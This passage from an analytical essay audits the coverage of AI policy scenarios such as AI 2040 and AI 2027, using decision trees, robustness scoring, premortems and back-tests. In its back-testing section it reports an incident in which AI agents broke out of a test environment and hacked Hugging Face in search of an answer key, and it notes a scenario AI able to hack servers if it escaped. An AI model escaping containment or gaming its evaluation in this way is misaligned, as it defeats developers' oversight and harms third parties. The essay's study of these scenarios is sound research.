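Omitting a branch can change the choice more abruptly when planners refuse to assign probabilities. These planners often choose the plan with the best worst case. Without a takeover branch, the rules for private firms win, with a worst-case score of 10 to 8. With one, their worst case falls to 0 and they lose, even if a takeover has only one chance in a thousand. Under this method, the decision to include a branch matters as much as a probability would. One absurd branch can rule out a good plan, so someone still has to judge which branches are plausible enough to include.

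### Robust over which futures?

Planners call a plan robust if it performs well across a range of futures. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) measured how much robustness results depend on the futures chosen. They used a standard hypothetical problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Less pollution protects the lake but costs money. They scored the same plans against different sets of scenarios, then used a rank correlation to compare how the plans ranked under each set. A value of +1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are completely reversed.

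The choice of scenarios had a large effect on the plans' robustness scores but a fairly small effect on their ranking. This helps anyone choosing between plans, and it fits the algebra, since scores can change without changing which plan ranks first. But all the scenarios varied the same five inputs, such as how fast the lake removes pollution naturally, within fixed ranges. None changed who ran the town or who was allowed to pollute. A takeover of AI labs is a change of that kind, so we can infer little about it from the lake results.

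In other cases the ranking of plans does change. McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in airport planning, where a fixed plan beat an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but lost to it over a wider range. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* found that the most robust designs for managing reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji River basin differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios was used.

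Omitted branches can still affect a plan when the planning method assigns no probabilities. Some methods are described as "scenario-neutral" because they test policies over many futures without estimating how likely each one is. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that these methods still rely on implicit assumptions about the range of futures and about whether the uncertain factors are independent.

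### The Centre for Future Generations' twenty policies

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has used its five AI scenarios this way. *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies for Europe that CFG expects to perform well in all five. The team started with more than forty candidates. Seven staff members independently scored each one for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each scenario. They also voted for their top ten. If three or more of them thought a policy had a serious downside in a particular scenario, or that its value depended heavily on which future came about, the team marked it as potentially controversial.

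None of the five scenarios is about a US government takeover of the labs, though Arms Race comes fairly close. In CFG's story, the president starts a secret project, known to only 200 people, with the three leading companies in government-owned data centres. The companies remain partners and keep selling products. The staff therefore tested each policy against partial state control, but only in a future where the United States was also racing China.

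The next table shows how a full takeover would affect five of the twenty policies. The last column is an inference from the benefits CFG describes.

| Policy | Benefit according to CFG | Likely effect of a US takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global standard | Companies accept shared safety rules because one European standard is easier than 27 national ones | Weaker, because a government lab may not need European customers |
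| Make digital regulation clearer | Start-ups stay in Europe, and foreign companies keep offering their systems there | The help for start-ups remains, but Washington decides on access to American systems |
| Create special zones for AI data centres | Europe has more computing power of its own | Stronger, because Europe can rely less on American systems |
| Protect Europe's position in the chip supply chain | Other countries have a reason not to cut Europe off | Much the same, because state-run labs need the same chips |
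| Hire AI experts into government | Officials can judge risks and negotiate | Much the same, or stronger |

Most of these policies would survive a takeover, but the code of practice is the most at risk. CFG rates the code as critical in Big AI, where it helps because dominant providers adopt it voluntarily. CFG also calls it valuable in Arms Race for maintaining minimum safety standards, but doesn't explain how a voluntary code would apply to a secret government project. The code could still cover the products that the companies sell to the public, so it would be useful but much less important.

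"Robust" here means robust across five scenarios. Adding a sixth can lower a policy's worst result but never raise it, so a larger set can only weaken the claim. CFG presents the scores as indicative and the list as incomplete. Still, all seven scorers worked for the organisation that wrote the scenarios, so they were unlikely to correct for a future the scenarios had missed.

The missing scenario also affects which policies make the list. CFG favored policies that work in many futures over those that suit only one. For example, Europe might negotiate an agreement with Washington on access to models run by the US government. This could be very valuable after a takeover but would do little in futures where companies run the models. Even if proposed, it would probably have scored too low to make the final twenty.

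### Early omissions

Leaving out a branch near the start of a tree removes everything that would have followed from it. Suppose *AI 2040* had a takeover node at the 2028 election. Each of its two outcomes leads to a choice among five plans, and China then either cooperates or refuses. This tree has 20 paths, and leaving out the takeover removes ten of them. If a takeover is considered only as a response to China's refusal of Plan A, leaving it out removes just one path.

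The error formula still works for an early omission, with V as the average over all the missing paths. But nobody can estimate that average well without drawing at least some of those paths, and the average leaves out choices that matter. Suppose three quarters of takeovers lead to a race with a risk of 0.75, and the rest lead to a deal with a risk of 0.15. The average is 0.60, the higher figure in the earlier example. An adviser who knew only that average would try to prevent a takeover, while one who saw the separate paths would also prepare to persuade the president to make a deal after a takeover, which could reduce the risk from 0.75 to 0.15.

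### The threat of a takeover

A possible takeover can change how labs behave even if it never happens. Suppose a lab must decide whether to let government inspectors in, which would cost it 5 percent of its value. If it refuses, it faces a 20 percent chance of a takeover that would cost it 60 percent, an expected loss of 12 percent. The lab therefore accepts the inspectors, and the government no longer has a reason to take over.

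A forecaster might cut the takeover branch from this story because a takeover almost never happens. But without that branch, the lab loses nothing by keeping the inspectors out, so the tree now predicts that it will. The error formula can't account for this change because it assumes that removing a branch doesn't affect the relative odds of the other branches or their outcomes.

A threat can also make labs behave worse. They might hide what their systems can do, move work abroad, or rush to finish a model before the government steps in. In the catastrophe example, with a takeover risk of 0.60, the true total was 0.364. If fear of a takeover made private labs more careful and lowered the risk in a private race from 0.40 to 0.35, the total would fall to 0.336. If fear made them hurry and raised that risk to 0.45, the total would rise to 0.392.

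There is little direct evidence about which effect is stronger. In CFG's Takeoff scenario, companies accept officials on their boards and let the National Security Agency vet their staff because they prefer partnership to regulation. This illustrates how a threat can work, but the scenario is fiction, and the threat is regulation rather than a takeover.

The real cases are hard to interpret. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic drew public attention to the question of when a government would decide that a lab is too important to stay private, which mostly specialists had discussed before. Every lab has since had reason to consider that question, but this doesn't show that any of them changed course because of it. OpenAI's reported offer of a small stake may have been meant to head off the much larger one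 that Senator Sanders proposed, but it could equally have come out of talks officials were already holding with AI companies.

### When an omission does no harm

An author can safely leave out a branch if its probability is negligible, but how small that is depends on the stakes. In the catastrophe example, with a takeover risk of 0.60, the error stays below one percentage point if q is below about 0.034. The evidence on a US takeover doesn't justify confidence in a figure that low. Authors also have to add up their omissions, since ten missing branches of 2 percent each together have as much probability as the takeover branch in the example. If a branch's probability is low only because the labs are responding to the threat, the branch has to stay.

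An omission is also harmless if including the branch wouldn't change the decision. For instance, better protection against the theft of AI models is worth having whether a company or a government runs the lab, so a planner deciding only on that protection can ignore who runs the lab. This justification applies to one decision at a time. When CFG built its scenarios, it asked whether varying a factor would change what a scenario meant for policymakers, and merged the variation into another scenario if it wouldn't. That was a sensible way to keep the set small, but the team finished the scenarios before it scored the forty policies, and a distinction that seemed unimportant in general might have mattered for one of them. The justification doesn't work for a pure forecast, because its readers may have any number of decisions in mind.

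Finally, a recommendation can justify omitting a branch by stating its scope. Because Plan A is a recommendation, it doesn't have to give the odds of every alternative. But the AI Futures Project also calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for", and that depends partly on whether the labs will still be private when a president tries to carry it out. Calling the plan a recommendation doesn't make clear whether it still applies after a takeover of the labs, but the plan could include a sentence such as "this plan assumes that private companies run the labs, and parts of it would need rewriting if they did not".

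A plan that makes an excluded event more likely needs more than a clear statement of scope. The reader who asked for a takeover branch in *AI 2040* expects that a president who signs a deal with China will also take over the labs. Suppose he is right, and the deal raises the probability of a takeover from 0.10 to 0.40. The rules for private firms would score 9 without the deal and 6 with it, while the rules for whoever controls the models would score 8 either way. Anyone who recommends the deal would then have to recommend the second set of rules too, or explain why the deal would not lead to a takeover.

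## How can a scenario's coverage be audited?

A reader can audit a scenario's coverage in seven steps:

1. Write out the implied tree: list the story's events in order, with who chose each one and what else could have happened.
2. Draw a grid of actors against the actions open to them, and note where the scenario uses each combination.
3. List the axes that have the same value in every branch.
4. Add a residual branch and give it a probability.
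5. Collect missing branches from outsiders who work independently of the author and of one another.
6. Test whether each candidate is consistent, and whether it would change the forecast or the decision.
7. Record what stays out, and why.

One person can do most of this audit using only the text. Step 5 requires other people and is the hardest to replace, because an auditor who shares the author's outlook will probably overlook the same things.

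### Actors and actions

A grid makes the auditor consider combinations that never come up in the story. Below is a small grid for AI 2040, with cells taken from Hamamoto's account of the five plans. A dash means no plan depends on that action, although it may occur in the text.

| Actor | Race ahead | Slow down or stop | Take over AI companies | Sabotage rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Plan D | Plans A and S | Plan B, in a national project | Plan B |
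| American AI companies | Plan D | Plan C, when the leading lab pauses | – | – |
| China's government | Plan C, as it closes the gap | Plans A and S, by agreement | – | Plan B, as both sides escalate |
| Other governments | Perhaps Plan S, in covert projects | Plans A and S, as members of the agreement | – | – |

Not every dash is a fault, but the column on taking over companies deserves a second look. It has no entry for China, although *AI 2027*, by the same group, had China's leader start to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Only Plan B fills the president's cell. An auditor who used ticks instead of plan names would not notice that the only takeover among the five plans is part of a fight with China.

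Diversity measures check a set of scenarios by counting the axes on which each pair differs. In a good small set, the scenarios differ from one another on many axes. Henrik Carlsen and colleagues combine this idea with a search for a policy's weak points in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (2016).

Take the earlier small grid, with its axes for control of the labs, relations with China and the pace of progress. Four stories about private labs can cover every pairing of relations and pace, but their average distance is only 1.33. These four do better:

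- private labs, deal, fast
- private labs, rivalry, slow
- state labs, deal, slow
- state labs, rivalry, fast

Every pair now differs on two axes, so the average distance is 2, and the author still has only four stories to write. However, the measure weights all axes equally and includes only those somebody has listed.

### Assumptions that carry the plan

Axes that never change are hard to spot because a story gives readers no reason to think about them. Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army around 1990, offers a structured way to search for them. The planner lists everything the plan assumes, including unstated assumptions, and checks whether each one is load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the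 plan's lifetime. For any assumption that is both, the planner looks for signposts (early signs of failure), shaping actions (which help to keep it true) and hedging actions (which prepare for its failure).

AI 2040 assumes that private companies still run the labs in 2029. This assumption is load-bearing because much of Plan A consists of rules for companies, and the events of 2026 suggest that it is also vulnerable. A signpost might be a law that lets a federal official veto a model's release. A hedge would be a version of Plan A for state-run labs.

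The scenario already treats another assumption this way. Plan A needs the deal with China to last, and the scenario hedges against its collapse through "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Hamamoto, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within reach of the other's military. A country that broke the deal would lose its computing power.

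RAND's case for assumption-based planning rests mainly on exercises in which planners used the method. These exercises show that the method is workable, but not that it helps planners overlook less.

### A number for everything else

AI 2040's authors do have a residual branch. Five of them gave odds for what will actually happen, with an "Other" category, and Hamamoto reports the ranges:

| Plan | Odds (%) |
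|---|---|
| A: deal with China | 3–15 |
| B: sabotage | 8–15 |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25 |
| C: the leading lab spends part of its lead | 10–20 |
| D: race | 25–50 |

C+ appears in a supplement rather than among the five plans in the main text, and its range there is higher than Plan A's. The team has since moved towards C+. In August 2026 it wrote that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then expand to international coordination, whereas AI 2040 puts the international deal first. Auditors might have found this gap early by checking whether the order of the two nodes could be reversed.

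The lowest figures in the table add up to 54, so if each author's odds total 100, none of them can have more than 46 percent left for "Other". Thomas Larsen gives Plan D 50 percent, which leaves him at most 21 percent. "Other" has to cover Plan S, any takeover of the labs outside Plan B, and whatever nobody thought of. Plan S should have its own figure because it is worked out and the authors take it seriously. The rest would then measure how much they think the list misses.

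### Asking people who weren't involved

A premortem is a meeting where people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Everyone first writes down reasons alone, which keeps the most senior person from setting the direction. The leader then takes one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out. For a scenario, the leader could say, "It is 2035, and this scenario was no help because of something it left out. What happened?"

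Klein says that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for it, citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But the experiment measured how many reasons people gave and of what kind, not whether the reasons were right. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to review a plan for a flu epidemic and found that a premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other kinds of critique did. Lower confidence is useful for an overconfident team, but it doesn't show that the team has found the branch that will matter.

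Working through a vivid story can make it seem more likely, so it is better to collect branches in one session and estimate their odds in another.

Outside reviewers should come from different fields. For AI 2040, they might include a procurement lawyer, someone who has worked in a Chinese ministry, and an engineer from a chip factory. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog told the team to talk to people who design robots and semiconductors and to press them for dates. thezvi would like to see more Chinese perspectives.

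Public comments are an easy substitute for independent lists. After listing the ten most common criticisms of AI 2040, thezvi found that a large percentage of the responses to his open thread were not on the list, which suggests that many objections had yet to be raised. But commenters have already read the scenario, and often each other's comments. An auditor who wants independent lists should ask for them before anyone reads the scenario, for example by describing the world of 2028 in a paragraph and asking what the president might do.

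### How many branches did both lists miss?

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. The same arithmetic works for lists of branches. Suppose one outsider lists 12 and another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The second person found half of the first person's 12 branches (6). If that person finds about half of all branches, the 10 on the second list are about half of the total, so the total is about 20. The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different branches, which leaves about 4 on neither list.

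With numbers this small, the result depends heavily on what counts as a match. If the auditor decides that "nationalisation" and "a national AI project" are different branches, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the estimated total rises to 24, with 7 branches on neither list. If the auditor instead finds one more match, only about 2 branches are on neither list.

The estimate also assumes that finding a branch on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when the forecasters share an outlook. Suppose there are 15 more branches that neither person would think of, because both learned about AI from the same books and friends. The true total is then 35, but the lists are unchanged, so the estimate is still 20.

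Even a partial blind spot shared by forecasters can make the estimated number of branches too low. For example, a scenario might have 20 familiar branches and 20 unfamiliar ones, with each forecaster having a 50 percent chance of listing any familiar branch and a 10 percent chance of listing any unfamiliar one. On average, each list would have 12 branches and two lists would share about 5.2, so the estimate would be about 28 (12 × 12 / 5.2) instead of 40. The familiar branches create most of the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

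An auditor should therefore treat the result as a minimum. The estimate can be too high if the two people's backgrounds differ so much that each tends to find what the other misses, but overestimating is the safer mistake. Published AI scenarios are poorly suited to this calculation because their authors have consulted one another.

### Testing the candidates

A consistency check removes candidate branches that contradict themselves. The auditor then tests whether each remaining branch would change the decision. Scenario discovery can help with this test where a computer model exists.

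Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert describe this method in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). Analysts run a model many times with different inputs and mark the runs in which a policy fails. A search algorithm then looks for a simple set of conditions, called a box, that contains many of the failures and few of the successes. Two measures describe how good the box is:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

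density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. A box defined by "rivals less than three months behind" contains 250 runs, of which 150 are failures. Its coverage is 75 percent (150 of the 200 failures), and its density is 60 percent (150 of the 250 runs). Adding the condition "weak inspections" shrinks the box to 100 runs with 90 failures, which raises density to 90 percent but lowers coverage to 45 percent.

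Coverage here has a narrower meaning than it does for a scenario tree, because it refers only to failures that the model produced. If control of the labs isn't an input, no run contains a takeover, and a box can reach 100 percent coverage even though the runs don't show how the plan would do after a takeover.

The AI Futures Project could apply the method to a question it has already modelled. In the discussion of its plan, one author says the team has a model of AI progress and another of secret AI projects. The team could run the two together thousands of times, mark the runs in which a secret project wins, and look for the conditions those runs share.

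Most candidate branches have no such model, so the auditor has to use rough scores. Eli Lifland, one of AI 2040's authors, has published some, though he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Hamamoto reports that Lifland gives Plan A a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future and plans B and C+ 25 percent each, a lead of 17 points for Plan A. Suppose Plan A trailed C+ by 20 points in an omitted branch. That branch would need a probability above 17 / (17 + 20), or 46 percent, to reverse the choice. Few candidates are that likely, though some sceptics would say slow progress is.

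The choice between Plans A and S is much easier to reverse. Lifland does not score Plan S, and AI 2040 says it might be better than Plan A. If Plan A led by only 2 points, a branch that favoured Plan S by 20 would reverse the choice if its probability were above 2 / 22, or about 9 percent. An auditor of AI 2040 should therefore look hardest for branches that affect these two plans differently.

### The gaps in AI 2040

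| Candidate gap | Where the text deals with it | Would it change the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Government takeover of the labs | Plan B merges them under the president; the other plans have no such step | Partly, because Plan A's rules would have to bind a government that runs labs itself |
| Slow progress | No plan; superintelligence is about a year away when the president chooses | Yes, on when to start and perhaps on whether to |
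| A breakthrough that needs little computing power | Plan A steers research away from new algorithms | Yes, because tracking chips would no longer be enough |
| War over Taiwan | Plans B and D raise the risk of a world war, but no plan starts with one | Mainly on timing, and on whether a deal is possible |
| Action by other states | They join the agreement in Plan A and press for one in Plan C | On details, unless a state outside the deal can build superintelligence |

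Slow progress is the easiest of these gaps to fix. thezvi, who favours serious work on Plan A, says that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should not want anything like the plan. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a future in which AI fails to deliver the rapid economic change its backers promised and private money for huge training facilities runs out. AI 2040 could cover this case by starting Plan A when AI reaches a milestone, such as automating most coding, instead of in 2029. The restrictions would then never take effect if AI didn't reach that milestone.

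Most new AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China, so losing the Taiwanese factories in a war would slow every lab, even without an agreement. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a participant who wants governments to destroy the whole chip supply chain guesses that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years. A war over Taiwan would do less damage, because the factories elsewhere and the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines would survive. But a war would also make it hard to imagine Chinese inspectors in American data centres. A planner who takes this branch seriously would track chips early, while both governments are still talking.

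Plan A includes other states, but mostly as countries that join the deal. It needs Canada and Mongolia to accept foreign data centres that a great power might attack, and each of those decisions could be a node. States that join and prosper also pose a danger. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that more and more companies and countries will acquire enough chips and software to start a dangerously fast burst of AI research. If the deal fails, there will be more racers than there are today, and one secret project could have superintelligence "within a week". Plan A again relies on the threat to destroy computing power. That threat deters open cheating by a country with vulnerable data centres, but it works less well against a project nobody has found.

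The scenario already includes two other branches that worry readers, and gives them probabilities. According to a reply under thezvi's post, the authors see about a 10 percent chance that a secret project reaches roughly top-expert ability undetected before 2040. They think there is about a 50 percent chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously weaken by then. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might run a secret project anyway, because joining the deal would at least slow America down. This is a good reason to think China might try, but the authors' 10 percent figure is the chance that such a project would succeed.

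If 50 percent of deals fail, the story in which the deal holds has a probability of only about 1.5 to 7.5 percent, half the odds given for Plan A, and the branch in which it breaks down is just as likely. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls breakdown a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

The authors' replies to readers form a partial record of what they left out and why. One reader asked about brain-computer implants, and an author answered that he doesn't expect them to raise intelligence much, and would probably have written a different scenario if he did. Another reader pointed out that the story never explains how AI systems become good at philosophy, which they need to be by its end. An author conceded the point and wrote, "I wish we'd written (and thought) about this more carefully." Both answers are useful, but they are in a long comment thread. A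 page in the scenario listing each omission with its reason would save readers from having to ask.

### A breakthrough that needs little computing power

The AI Futures Project's Plan A controls AI mainly by controlling chips. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the plan argues that this could fail because, if researchers can still talk freely, somebody will probably discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI can run on modest hardware. He would restrict the spread of research as governments restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons, with security clearances and with Chinese and American officials in each other's labs. Plan A does nearly the opposite: it requires companies to publish their methods.

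Hamamoto reports that within a year of the deal, inspectors account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 2,800 leading chips. A system that could be trained on 1,000 chips would fall below that limit. Scott Alexander concedes that this kind of deal stops working once people can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns.

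The authors reply that Plan A does slow the search for better algorithms, because it steers companies towards larger training runs and lets regulators ban dangerous research. They also think that censoring researchers would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system is safe, though one of them is open to stricter rules if there is enough political will. Their main reply, in the thread under thezvi's post, is that sudden advances of this kind are rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and the author who answers sees no reason they would try much harder under Plan A.

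The argument from rarity is reasonable but weaker than it sounds. If an event has not happened in n years, a standard rule due to Laplace puts the chance that it happens at least once in the next k years at k / (n + k + 1). Counting the 70 years since 1956, when AI became a field of research, gives 10 / 81, or 12 percent over ten years. Counting only the 14 years since 2012, when modern neural networks took off, gives 10 / 25, or 40 percent. The rule is crude and tends to overstate the chance of events that are hard to bring about, but it shows that a short record without an event is weak evidence that the event is unlikely.

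Plan A might also increase the effort put into the search, because by 2035 its world has huge numbers of AI systems as capable as top human experts, along with a public library of almost all AI research. Plan A answers that regulators would monitor what those systems do, so nobody could easily use them for forbidden research. The reply to the low-compute objection therefore depends on monitoring as well as on history.

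Another participant in the LessWrong discussion doubts that regulators could manage it. In his imagined example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI "smoother", and academics notice that the AI also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that an offshore data centre is harming fish. By the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, other companies have copied the method. He concludes that rules on algorithms could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and would rather control chips and factories, which are physical objects. One participant says that Romeo Dean, who led the scenario's verification work, has accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation, because transparency alone won't do enough.

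More efficient hardware is a different risk. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects new kinds of analogue computer to run today's best models on about 20 watts, possibly from the early 2030s. He offers no evidence for the date. Even if he is right, somebody would have to manufacture the machines, so inspectors could monitor the factories. An algorithm is harder to monitor because it can spread as a file.

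This gap deserves its own branch because it affects plans A and S differently. Plan S bans research into better algorithms, and progress in the scenario becomes at least ten times slower. That would help delay a breakthrough, but if one came anyway, governments under Plan S would have less safety research to draw on.

### Back-testing AI 2027

A back-test compares an old tree with later events. A vague enough tree can be read as covering anything, so the auditor needs to define coverage before making the comparison. Under a strict rule, the tree covered an event only if a reader at the time could have pointed to a node where the event was an option and said what would follow.

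In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, says a model used unknown security flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked the company in search of an answer key. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its August investigation that about 700 agents took part and seemed to be trying to learn how the scoring worked more than to steal the answers. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it paused training of its latest models again after further incidents.

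| Event in 2026 | Nearest point in AI 2027 | Did the tree have room for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could hack its way onto other servers if it escaped | For the ability, but not for an attack |
| OpenAI's pauses | In October 2027, a committee votes on whether to slow down | For a slowdown, but not for one that a company starts on its own after an accident |

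*AI 2027* got the ingredients of the Hugging Face attack right. Kokotajlo similarly thinks the real attack combined things that AI systems had already done separately. But in his scenario, the first serious evidence against an AI system comes from inside the company and reaches the public through a leaked memo. A reader who had prepared for that would have expected a debate about whether the evidence was real. The real attack had a victim, and no leak was needed to reveal it.

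The pauses fit less well. AI 2027 treats slowing down as a single large decision, the committee's vote, that determines the whole future, whereas OpenAI stopped some work, resumed it, and stopped again within about two months. To represent this, the tree would need several small decision nodes for the companies, each with a branch back to normal work. AI 2027's statement that events might run up to five times slower could be read as allowing for such pauses, but it would cover any delay without explaining why it happened.

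The authors' own grading of AI 2027 is mostly about speed. In August 2026 they estimated that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario had predicted, Hamamoto reports. Measured from April 2025, that pace would move the committee's vote from October 2027 to between January and November 2028. So even a modest error in pace would put the story's main decision in a presidential election year, with candidates competing over AI policy. Astral Codex Ten credits the scenario with foreseeing the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, but Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write AI 2027, so this is also self-assessment.

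Inference Magazine's early review of *AI 2027* is more independent. The reviewer objected to the scenario's pace, and thought that AI able to outdo the best human programmers might arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035 and would make AI research 1.2 to 3 times faster, rather than 5 times, as in the scenario. The reviewer also identified what amounts to a missing branch. American leaders in *AI 2027* are delighted at the prospect of decisive victory over China, but the reviewer argued that great powers fear upsetting the nuclear balance, and that each side would want to verify what the other's AI can do. Both endings include a deal between the two countries, but it comes late, and their AI systems negotiate it. The scenario has no branch in which the two governments agree to check each other's AI before the committee's vote. Plan A, released fifteen months later by the group behind *AI 2027*,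 centres on that kind of verification.

Two dramatic events are too few to grade a scenario, and anyone choosing them already knows how they turned out. A fairer test would have someone who hasn't read AI 2027 list the 20 most important AI events since its publication, and have somebody else look for each one in the tree. Even if the tree included all 20, it could still omit a plausible branch that events didn't follow, and none of the seven steps can rule that out.
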